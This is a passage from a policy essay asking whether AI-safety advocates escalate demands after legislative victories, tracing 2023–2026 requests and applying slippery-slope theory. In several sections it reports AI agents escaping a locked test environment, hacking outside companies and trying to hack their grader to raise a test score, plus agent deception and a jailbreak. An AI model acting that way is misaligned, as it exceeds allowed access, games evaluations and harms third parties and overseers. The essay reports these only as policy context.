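| | Karnofsky in 2026, for Anthropic alone | A situation in which stopping was the best way to sound the alarm |
| | Erdil, by implication | The right time arriving, though "too early" sets no date |
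| Opposes one | Belrose | Evidence that a pause would make AI safer |
| | wolajacy | Confidence that development could restart |

The last column's entries for the two opponents are inferred from their arguments. Probably few thoughtful people hold a position that nothing could change. Even Amodei is, strictly speaking, a conditional supporter of stopping. In a sentence Lifland quotes, he rejects a pause but also promises to stop if he loses faith that AI can be safe.

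An advocate with a concealed preference already wants a pause but hides it while asking for disclosure rules. If Congress passed the rules and the advocate then demanded a pause, critics could fairly say the earlier request had been misleading. An advocate with a conditional preference doesn't want a pause yet and says what would change that. In 2023 Karnofsky already wanted a pause and said so, but chose not to make campaigning for it a priority, so his preference was neither concealed nor conditional.

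Conditional supporters are the hardest to classify as escalating or not. Suppose an advocate says in 2026 that governments should halt training if a model can copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal. A model does so in 2028, and the advocate demands a halt. This is escalation in the plain sense, because the advocate is now asking for more. But the advocate's views haven't changed, and the 2026 statement made the demand predictable. Even if Congress had passed three AI laws in between, it would be wrong to call the escalation success-driven, because the model's behavior prompted it.

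Other conditions for seeking a pause would be met if incremental regulation succeeded. Karnofsky held back from calling for a pause partly because he feared loopholes and weak enforcement, and Carlsmith has similar doubts about what governments could verify. If incremental laws gave officials good records of where the chips were, and inspectors who could check how companies used them, these practical objections would be weaker. An advocate who had held back only because of them would then have a reason to call for a pause. The critics would be right that the earlier laws had led to the larger demand, even though the advocate had never hidden anything. A company that opposes a pause under all circumstances should therefore worry more about laws that make one enforceable than about laws that only make companies publish documents.

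Conditions based on AI's abilities have a different problem: they can be met sooner than expected. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's policy wrote that the ideal time to halt would be at roughly the capability levels expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, the commenter would have expected those levels to be more than three years away. A demand for a halt in 2027 could therefore look like impatience, even though the condition had not changed. The commenter also admitted that the main reason to have supported an earlier, shorter pause was that it would have made later ones much more likely. This is close to the strategy critics suspect, although the commenter wanted to start with a pause rather than a disclosure law.

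It can also be hard to tell whether a condition has been met. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI to remain in this uncertain state for a long time. An advocate could call for a pause at the start of that period and a company could refuse one until the end, with both claiming to have kept their word.

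In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving raises the related objection that a company promising to pause only if others do would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. He would rather have a company stop first, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This asks more of the company at the outset than a promise to stop later, but gives it a clearer way to end the pause.

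People can also withdraw conditions, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold. An advocacy group would have the opposite incentive and might be too quick to announce that its condition had been met.

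Critics should give more weight to a condition if the advocate published it before the event and somebody else can check it. "We will ask for a halt if a model escapes and outside investigators confirm it" is a fairly good condition. "We will ask for a halt when the danger is too great" would allow an advocate to demand one at any time. Even a precise condition doesn't oblige opponents to accept a pause, but it lets both sides argue in advance about whether the event would justify one.

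## How advocates' requests changed from 2023 to 2026

Advocates' most prominent requests have shrunk and then grown since 2023. In March 2023, when no American state had a law on frontier AI, they asked for a pause. By 2025 they were asking California for disclosure rules, and in the summer of 2026 some of them began asking for a slowdown. If winning makes advocates bolder, their requests should grow after a law passes, not shrink first.

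These requests came mostly from different people, so the changes don't prove that anyone escalated. A better test is to follow the same people from one request to the next and see what happened in between.

### The open letter of March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The signatories, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, also asked for incremental regulation in the form of new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI.

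The copy of the text at Longterm Wiki sets a much stricter condition than a six-month wait, saying that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Nobody could promise such confidence by September 2023, so signatories who took the sentence literally were already asking for an indefinite pause, before any legislative victory could have encouraged them.

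No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's next major request was the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, which would have stopped less AI development than the pause. The statement appeared about three weeks after California adopted SB 53, but that success probably doesn't explain it, because the institute had already asked for a pause before advocates had won anything.

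Many experts who didn't ask for an immediate pause already supported a conditional one. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for such pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If one of these experts later demanded a pause, their view would not necessarily have changed.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

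State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster.

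Anthropic never fully embraced the bill. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls having mixed feelings about it. He feared that a law written before the dangers were clear would create pointless paperwork and miss the risks that mattered. OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered the most expensive models even when companies used them for harmless tasks.

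Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or prohibit the release of dangerous models. Encode co-sponsored this bill too.

Advocates therefore asked for less after a defeat, which doesn't fit the idea that their demands only ever grow. But critics can argue that if advocates respond to a veto by asking for less, they may respond to a signed bill by asking for more. Amodei supports this reading when he describes the transparency laws and similar policies of those years as "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

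Results in other states were mixed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that lowered the fines and brought it much closer to SB 53. Illinois then went further than California with SB 315. *AI #170*, which thezvi wrote in May 2026 when the bill was about to become law, describes it as a variation on the California and New York laws with an added requirement for third-party audits.

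California's law seems to have limited what New York's governor would accept and given Illinois something to build on. The Illinois bill is the clearest case of advocates asking for more in one law than in the last, and it came before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident. The increase was modest, though, because SB 1047 had included audits two years earlier, and advocates had only recovered part of what they had already asked for.

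### What the companies asked for in June 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still criticised voices that "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" (quoted by thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). In February, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

In June Amodei asked for binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to go beyond President Trump's executive order and make testing mandatory. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them. He added that AI systems might soon be more like nuclear weapons material than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

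This step best fits the critics' prediction. Anthropic had helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asked for much more within months. Amodei said that disclosure would reveal the risks, and lawmakers could then write stricter laws aimed at them. A company that opposes strict AI laws could reasonably conclude that transparency bills are meant to lead to stricter ones.

Amodei attributes the change mainly to Claude Mythos Preview. Lawmakers didn't need a state disclosure law to learn how well it could hack, and New York's law would not take effect until 2027. He also thinks a public backlash had made politicians unusually willing to act. The state laws may have helped by showing that AI bills could pass, though he doesn't say so.

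OpenAI also published a framework for federal rules that June. It proposed evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, and a stronger federal testing centre that would measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that some of these obligations couldn't work without earlier government steps that the framework didn't state. OpenAI had argued against both California bills, so their outcomes can't have encouraged it in the way that critics expect a victory to encourage advocates.

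The same month, the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Claude Fable model. Liron Shapira, who already wanted a pause, was delighted, though he thought officials had acted for bad reasons and "like a clown show". In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he called the block a precedent and said "we can only go from here". He asked for no more than before, but the block made him more confident that a government could stop an AI model.

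### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet, and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He then said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

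A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

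The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote about it, a little under half of them from Anthropic. By one rough count using LinkedIn staff numbers, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

The letter probably wasn't mainly a reaction to the hack, despite its timing. Collecting more than a thousand signatures from competing companies normally takes longer than a week, and the text is about automated research and doesn't mention escaped agents. The hack may have persuaded more people to sign without changing the letter's text.

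The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development" in the near future. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Carroll raised the possibility of a ban before the government had granted the letter's first request, though critics, presumably including viemccoy, could still call it escalation if he asks for one in 2027.

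Nate Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it played down the danger. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Soares already wanted to stop superintelligence development, so his demands hardly increased with the letter.

thezvi also explained how the hack had changed his own. Before it, he considered a compulsory slowdown premature, but wanted companies to have to stop training if they failed safety tests. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models, and that everyone had less time to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. He was mostly applying a rule he already held to a company that now seemed to have failed the test.

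### Amodei's September essay and the replies

The Hugging Face incident became a much bigger story over the next six weeks. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that in mid-August people were still far more upset about data centres. Newspaper editors had long dismissed AI safety as speculation. In Sun's view, they changed their minds because a real company had lost control of its agents, which then hacked another company. Public anger about data centres then merged with fear of the models. In the same conversation, Nathan Lambert found the incident less surprising, since OpenAI had told a very persistent model to hack and had removed its safeguards.

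The California, New York and Illinois laws did not require companies to slow down. On September 3 the lawmakers behind them, including Wiener, called on companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once, with outsiders checking compliance. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

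Critics can fairly point to this statement, because people who had won disclosure laws were now asking for a slowdown. They said they had written the three strongest state laws "enacted in the country (so far)", which suggests they hoped to pass more. Passing those laws also gave them a standing that five ordinary state legislators would lack. But they addressed the companies because they thought legislatures were too slow, and they cited recent hacks and deception by AI agents as the reason for their request.

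Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days later. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians responded by calling for new safety rules. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its performance. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

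He also said he hadn't supported the 2023 letter because the models of that time couldn't plan, deceive or hack well enough to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. By his account, his request grew because extra time had become more useful. He considered the models of 2026 a "gold mine" for this research and thought an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

In July, Amodei signed the employees' letter, which asked only for the means to slow down. Less than seven weeks later, he was asking for an actual slowdown. Congress had passed no AI law in the meantime.

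The other company leaders reacted very differently:

- **Sam Altman** agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- **Elon Musk** wrote "Dario is right", according to TimesLIVE. But he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.
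- **Mark Zuckerberg** rejected an industry-wide slowdown. He thought competition and liability gave each company enough reason to be careful, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same.

Musk was asking for less than he had in 2023, when he wanted companies to stop training. His case shows that not everyone who supports "pacing" is part of a growing movement for a pause.

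Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Alberto, Altman answered, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further than Amodei and backed calls for a pause.

Some of what Amodei wanted happened quickly. By the end of September, the White House had an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended embedded evaluators and similar measures, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The companies had more trouble keeping their promises. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators at the companies did not get the full access that employees have, partly because the companies wanted to protect their secrets.

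Anthropic's legislative requests then briefly became weaker in some respects. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law. By November 30, Amodei was asking for more than he had in September. He wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. He also wanted a legal speed limit on using AI to build AI.

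### Ezra Klein and recursive self-improvement

In a New York Times column on September 20, Ezra Klein called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The economist Tyler Cowen replied two days later, and the column also came up in Shapira's interview with Hastings-Woodhouse.

Klein was concerned more about AIs' recent behaviour than about predictions. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* quotes him saying on his podcast that people's physical infrastructure runs on code and "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". The article's writer usually disagrees with Klein but was persuaded by the same incidents. Neither man had campaigned for an AI law, won it, and then demanded more.

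The scope of such a ban is hard to define. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes people using AI as a tool to build better AI, which they have done for years, from AI systems controlling the development of their successors with little human oversight. He would outlaw the latter worldwide, but he fears that the movement will come to treat any use of AI in AI research as sinister, much as he thinks the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth.

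Ball had signed the employees' letter in July and said it was negligent not to plan for a slowdown. His later objections show that someone can support the first request but resist the next, and that critics aren't the only ones who see the movement's demands growing.

No government has adopted Klein's ban. The closest prominent proposal is Amodei's, for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that makes future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt as safety work.

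### Organisations that stayed in the debate

Comparing the same organisations over several years avoids mistaking newcomers for converts.

| Organisation | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised to pause its own work if safeguards fell behind; had mixed feelings about SB 1047 | Backed disclosure laws | Dropped its pause promise; asked for mandatory tests, then a slowdown, then legal speed limits | Grew for the industry, shrank for Anthropic acting alone |
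| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 1047 | Co-sponsored SB 53 | Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's draft bill as too weak | Shrank, then probably grew |
| OpenAI | Asked for licensing in 2023; opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Argued against SB 53 | Asked for federal rules, then supported pacing | Shrank, then grew |

Encode's entry for 2026 depends on one person, Calvin, who was its general counsel when SB 53 passed and had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. In the list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, he objected that Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. His complaint suggests that he wants officials to be able to stop a release, which SB 53 doesn't allow. But SB 1047 would have prohibited dangerous releases, so Calvin was defending something advocates had already wanted in 2024.

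The Center for AI Safety began asking for more before it had won anything. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't ask for any law. The next year its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a strategy that relied on deterrence between governments rather than a pause. PauseAI narrowed its demands in one respect when it stopped suggesting that individual countries pause alone.

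None of these groups moved steadily from asking for disclosure to asking for a global halt. Anthropic's public requests come closest to that pattern, but its chief executive still rejects a pause.

### Did victories or events come first?

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at what each group had won since its previous request and what had alarmed people shortly before the new one.

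| Stronger request in 2026 | Law the same people had won since their last request | Alarming event shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: mandatory tests (June) | Disclosure laws in three states | Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
| OpenAI: federal obligations (June) | None | Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
| Employees: tools for slowing down (July) | None | Hugging Face disclosure |
| State lawmakers: agreed pacing (September 3) | Their own three laws | Several incidents with rogue agents |
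| Amodei: an actual slowdown (September 12) | None | Fuller accounts of Hugging Face, faster progress |
| Klein: a ban on recursive self-improvement (September 20) | None | The same, and Coxon's resignation |

All six requests followed an alarming event, but only two followed a legislative victory. So much went wrong in 2026 that almost any request would have followed an alarming event, so the four requests that didn't follow a victory are more informative. OpenAI had argued against the laws that other companies and advocates won, but it later asked for stronger rules.

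People who asked for more also cited events as their reason. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) is typical. Its writer had become sceptical of AI's abilities after using GPT-4, but now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies immediately. The essay attributes the change to AI solving famous mathematical problems over the summer, at least 20 felonies by rogue AIs, and companies making their models' reasoning harder to read. However, stated reasons are weak evidence of why requests changed. An advocate who asked for more because the last bill passed easily would have good reason to cite the latest hack instead.

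Advocates' requests grew little between September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, and the following spring, when Mythos Preview alarmed people. New York weakened its bill, Illinois legislators worked on adding audits, Amodei criticised calls for extreme action, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Only the audits were a clear increase, which suggests that victories alone aren't enough to raise demands much. Then, during about five months of incidents and rapid progress, Anthropic went from supporting transparency laws to asking for a slowdown.

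Faster progress was a separate cause, and it continued after the summer. The evaluation group METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Dean Ball notes that some researchers were unconvinced, because Anthropic had redacted much of the data and its spending on computing power was growing even faster. But Amodei and the employees were reacting to what they had seen inside their companies before METR published anything.

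Commercial interest may explain part of the change too. Alberto points out that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier when Amodei proposed slowing down, so a slowdown might preserve their lead. Anthropic was also about to go public. Tech Trenches notes that its shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay became news, although an index was adding the stock that day. If companies asked for pacing to protect their position, neither their victories nor the Hugging Face incident would be the real cause. This suspicion applies much less to Klein or the state lawmakers.

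The timing suggests that events, more than earlier successes, led advocates to make most of the strong requests of 2026. Earlier successes may plausibly explain the audits in Illinois and part of what Anthropic asked for in June. Both probably influenced the state lawmakers, who had a reason to ask for more after the incidents and an audience because of their laws.

### The limits of three years of evidence

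By the summer of 2026, advocates had won only three notable state laws, all within about nine months, and no comparable federal law. Nobody knows how they would behave after a major victory in Congress. A law's effects on advocacy can also take years to appear, because a group may need time to hire staff and recruit allies after a success. Six months without escalation are therefore not enough to rule out that success leads advocates to escalate.

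Victories and events can also jointly lead to stronger demands. An incident may have this effect only because earlier campaigns had taught legislators whom to call. A reporting law may make companies disclose accidents they would otherwise have hidden, and those accidents may then lead to demands for a pause. Events would seem responsible because the demands followed the accidents, but critics would be right to say that the law had contributed. New York's law has not taken effect yet, so it is too early to look for this pattern.

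The record also covers mostly advocates who spoke publicly. It contains little about those who got the disclosure law they wanted and moved on to another subject, or those who privately wanted a pause all along. Counting only the most prominent requests would make escalation look more common than it was.

A clearer test of whether advocates would escalate would need a modest federal law, followed by a year or two without a serious AI accident or a sudden jump in capability. Hardly any month since the spring of 2026 has been free of such events.

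## Whether one restriction makes the next more likely

A first law could lead to a stronger one even if no advocate became more ambitious. For example, the first law might make the stronger one cheaper to administer, or lead legislators to believe that voters would welcome it. People who make a slippery slope argument oppose an acceptable first step because they think it makes an unacceptable later step more likely. Many people dismiss such arguments because legislators who pass one law are free to reject the next.

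The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, replies that the people who decide on the second law may not be the people who wanted only the first. He asks whether decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will adopt decision B, which you oppose. A clear difference between A and B won't prevent this if other voters don't care about the difference. Volokh agrees that slippery slopes would be rare if everybody were well informed, held fixed opinions and liked a policy less the further it lay from their favourite. He describes several ways real politics differs from this, but doesn't think they all apply in every case. Of the six routes he lists from gun registration to gun confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible.

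### How a first AI law could lead to a second

One restriction can make the next easier to carry out. A government that has registered guns knows which houses to search, so confiscation becomes easier even if nobody has changed their mind about guns. A reporting duty could do the same for AI licensing. To license frontier models, a government must know who is training them, have a secure way to receive confidential documents, and employ people who can evaluate safety plans. Under a law like ARI's blueprint, which combines quarterly reports with inspections, it would already have all of these. A few years of experience might also persuade doubters that officials could run a larger program.

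Volokh's figures for a vote on street cameras, applied here to AI laws, show how one restriction could make the next more likely. Suppose 20% of voters oppose any AI law, 20% want reporting but not licensing, and 60% want licensing but would accept reporting. Suppose also that either law requires a new agency, and that 30% of each of the last two groups refuse to pay for one. Licensing then fails with 42% support, but reporting passes with 56%. A few years later the agency exists, so nobody objects to the cost of creating it, and licensing passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only reporting still oppose licensing, but their support for reporting helped licensing pass.

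Reports can make legal action easier too. Volokh thinks a gun register might give the police grounds for a search warrant. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would have to justify any lasting emergency order in court, and officials who had been reading a company's reports for years would have much more evidence.

How much easier licensing becomes depends on the first law. SB 53 assigns no one to check companies' safety plans, so a licensing agency in California would still have to hire nearly all its staff. The federal government has also gained some of the necessary expertise without any such law. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the major companies. But the government has no published standard for which test results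 lead to which restrictions. The greatest obstacle to a global pause is getting other countries to agree and checking that they comply, and an American reporting law would do little to help with either.

Laws can also change what people think. Few voters have time to study AI, so they may reasonably take a safety law as a sign that experts found a real danger. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when a subject is complicated, many people have no strong feelings about it, and they trust the lawmakers. AI is complicated, and it still ranked low among voters' concerns in the autumn of 2026, but it is less clear that voters trust the lawmakers. Volokh also expects laws that look like deals for special interests to have less influence, and opponents already describe the AI laws that Anthropic supports in that way.

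A law's supporters can't control which lesson people draw from it. They might argue that companies should have to report accidents because the public has a right to know, or because nobody should build powerful AI without government supervision. Voters who remember only the supervision argument will find licensing easier to accept.

A first law may also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people split evenly on whether a cheap camera or a mid-range one was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-range model to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, mandatory testing may look drastic when companies have no duties, but once they have to publish safety plans, it becomes the middle option between the existing law and licensing. But a radical bill can have this effect without passing, as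 the Sanders and Casar bill already does by making mandatory testing look mild.

AI safety laws are unusually hard for voters to evaluate from experience. Supporters can credit a law for a year without a disaster and ask to extend it, but they can also call it too weak if a disaster happens. Volokh suggests that people who fear further restrictions should insist on a sound method of evaluating the first law while the bill is still under debate.

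Small changes can add up because hardly anyone fights each one. Journalists prefer a new story to another step in an old one, and a person who campaigns against a minor amendment can look petty or extreme. Illinois made a change of about this size when it added outside audits to rules resembling those of California and New York. A regulator could make smaller ones, such as adding a single danger to the list that companies must address. However, AI companies employ lobbyists to notice such changes. Small changes could plausibly produce much stricter technical rules, but they can't produce a treaty with China without attracting attention.

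Some laws create groups that benefit when those laws are expanded. If audits become compulsory, audit firms will have money and a reason to lobby for more audits. But these firms need companies to keep releasing new models, so they would probably support stricter testing and oppose a global pause.

A law can also shrink the group that opposes the next step. In Volokh's example, half of voters own guns, 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban, and 75% of non-owners support one, so 52.5% of voters oppose the ban. If a training requirement discourages buyers until only 40% of voters own guns, opposition falls to 47% without anyone changing their mind. A disclosure law has no such effect, because it doesn't stop anyone from using AI. While legislators argue about disclosure, more people come to rely on AI and would have something to lose if progress stopped.

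Finally, winning can make a movement look powerful. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Legislators can only guess how many votes they will lose over an issue, and they revise that guess when one side wins. A federal AI law that passed despite the companies' opposition would probably make Congress more willing to pass another. Legislators would learn much less about advocates' strength from a law that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed.

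### Voters who prefer either extreme to the middle

A moderate law is unstable if enough people would rather have either no law or a strict one. The table adapts one of Volokh's examples to a legislature with 100 members, in which a bill needs 55 votes because presidents can veto bills and committees can block them.

| Members | Order of preference | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No law, disclosure, licensing | The less regulation, the better |
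| 20 | No law, licensing, disclosure | AI needs no law, but a law that companies can get round is worse than a strict one |
| 20 | Disclosure, no law, licensing | Openness is useful, but licensing would stifle research |
| 10 | Disclosure, licensing, no law | Disclosure is best, but any law is better than none |
| 40 | Licensing, disclosure, no law | The danger is serious |

Suppose a bill needs a majority in a 100-member legislature. If licensing were proposed first, it would get 50 votes and fail. A disclosure bill would get 70 and pass. Licensing would then get 60, because the members who like disclosure alone least would switch to supporting licensing. A later attempt to repeal licensing would get only 50 votes and fail. Disclosure couldn't have passed without 20 members who thought licensing would stifle research, and those members would end up with the result they like least.

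For this to happen, at least 15 members must prefer no law to licensing, and licensing to disclosure. Nobody knows whether Congress has that many. The trouble outside evaluators had getting full access to the companies could persuade such members to support strict enforcement.

State laws may already be making federal regulation more likely in a similar way. A company might like no regulation best, but prefer a single federal law to dozens of different state laws. As states pass more laws, the company goes from opposing federal regulation to supporting it. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it argued against both California bills and later asked for federal rules, though the alarm about AI hacking could also explain the change. But such a company wants a mild federal law that overrides state laws, which could leave some states with less regulation than they had at the start.

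### The restriction of Claude Fable

The American government imposed a much stronger restriction in June 2026 without passing a disclosure law first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, released to the public only days earlier. Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

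Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which they feared would help hackers. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blames the export controls on the company's response to those concerns. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Some observers suspected a different motive, since the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

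The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Neither Anthropic nor the government explained what technical changes, if any, had resolved the government's concerns.

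The Fable order did almost the opposite of what a global pause would do. It took a finished model away from customers but let Anthropic keep building the next one, apart from the disruption to its foreign employees. The order showed that American officials can take an AI model off the market overnight. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop companies from training new models, and it is no evidence of whether China would do the same.

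In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira valued the order mainly for its effect on attitudes. He said it had smashed the Overton window, the range of policies people consider possible, because technology companies could no longer think of themselves as "untouchable". One of his interviewers, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that the industry had been deluded about this, but worried that selective and vengeful regulation would make companies distrust the government. Both effects are plausible, because supporters of a pause can cite Fable as evidence that governments can act, while opponents of licensing can use it to show how arbitrary that action might be.

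A second restriction followed two weeks later, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. An executive order signed earlier that month had set up a review of new models that was supposed to be voluntary, but officials were to approve access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead before more agencies had agreed.

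This is good evidence that one restriction can make another easier. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in an evening, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. But officials had been worried about AI hacking since Anthropic presented its first Mythos model in April, and that worry could have led to both restrictions.

When the US government used its export powers to block a frontier AI model, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime, which the administration had always said it opposed. The regime had no formal tests, no thresholds and no new law behind it. A frightened government with broad export powers didn't need a disclosure law to block a model. Voting down a modest law to prevent strong restrictions would have left those powers in place.

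### Rules that widen without help from advocates

Officials can build a policy from individual decisions, because each one becomes a precedent for the next. Hoefer describes two tests that the government might adopt this way. It could restrict a model only if the model let an enemy do something that other available tools did not, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability had become. The broader test might cover nearly every frontier model, but it would be far easier to apply, because officials wouldn't need to know what every other model could do. Hoefer thinks agencies tend to favor the broader test for this reason, whether or not it is the better policy.

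Falling costs could also lead to broader rules. In September 2026 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years.

Some people propose a treaty between the United States and China because they think only those countries' companies are big enough to matter. That may be true of a capability that costs $1 billion, but thousands of companies, universities and government agencies around the world could afford one that costs $1 million. To control it, regulators would have to monitor all of them, and eventually monitor ordinary computers as well as specialised AI chips.

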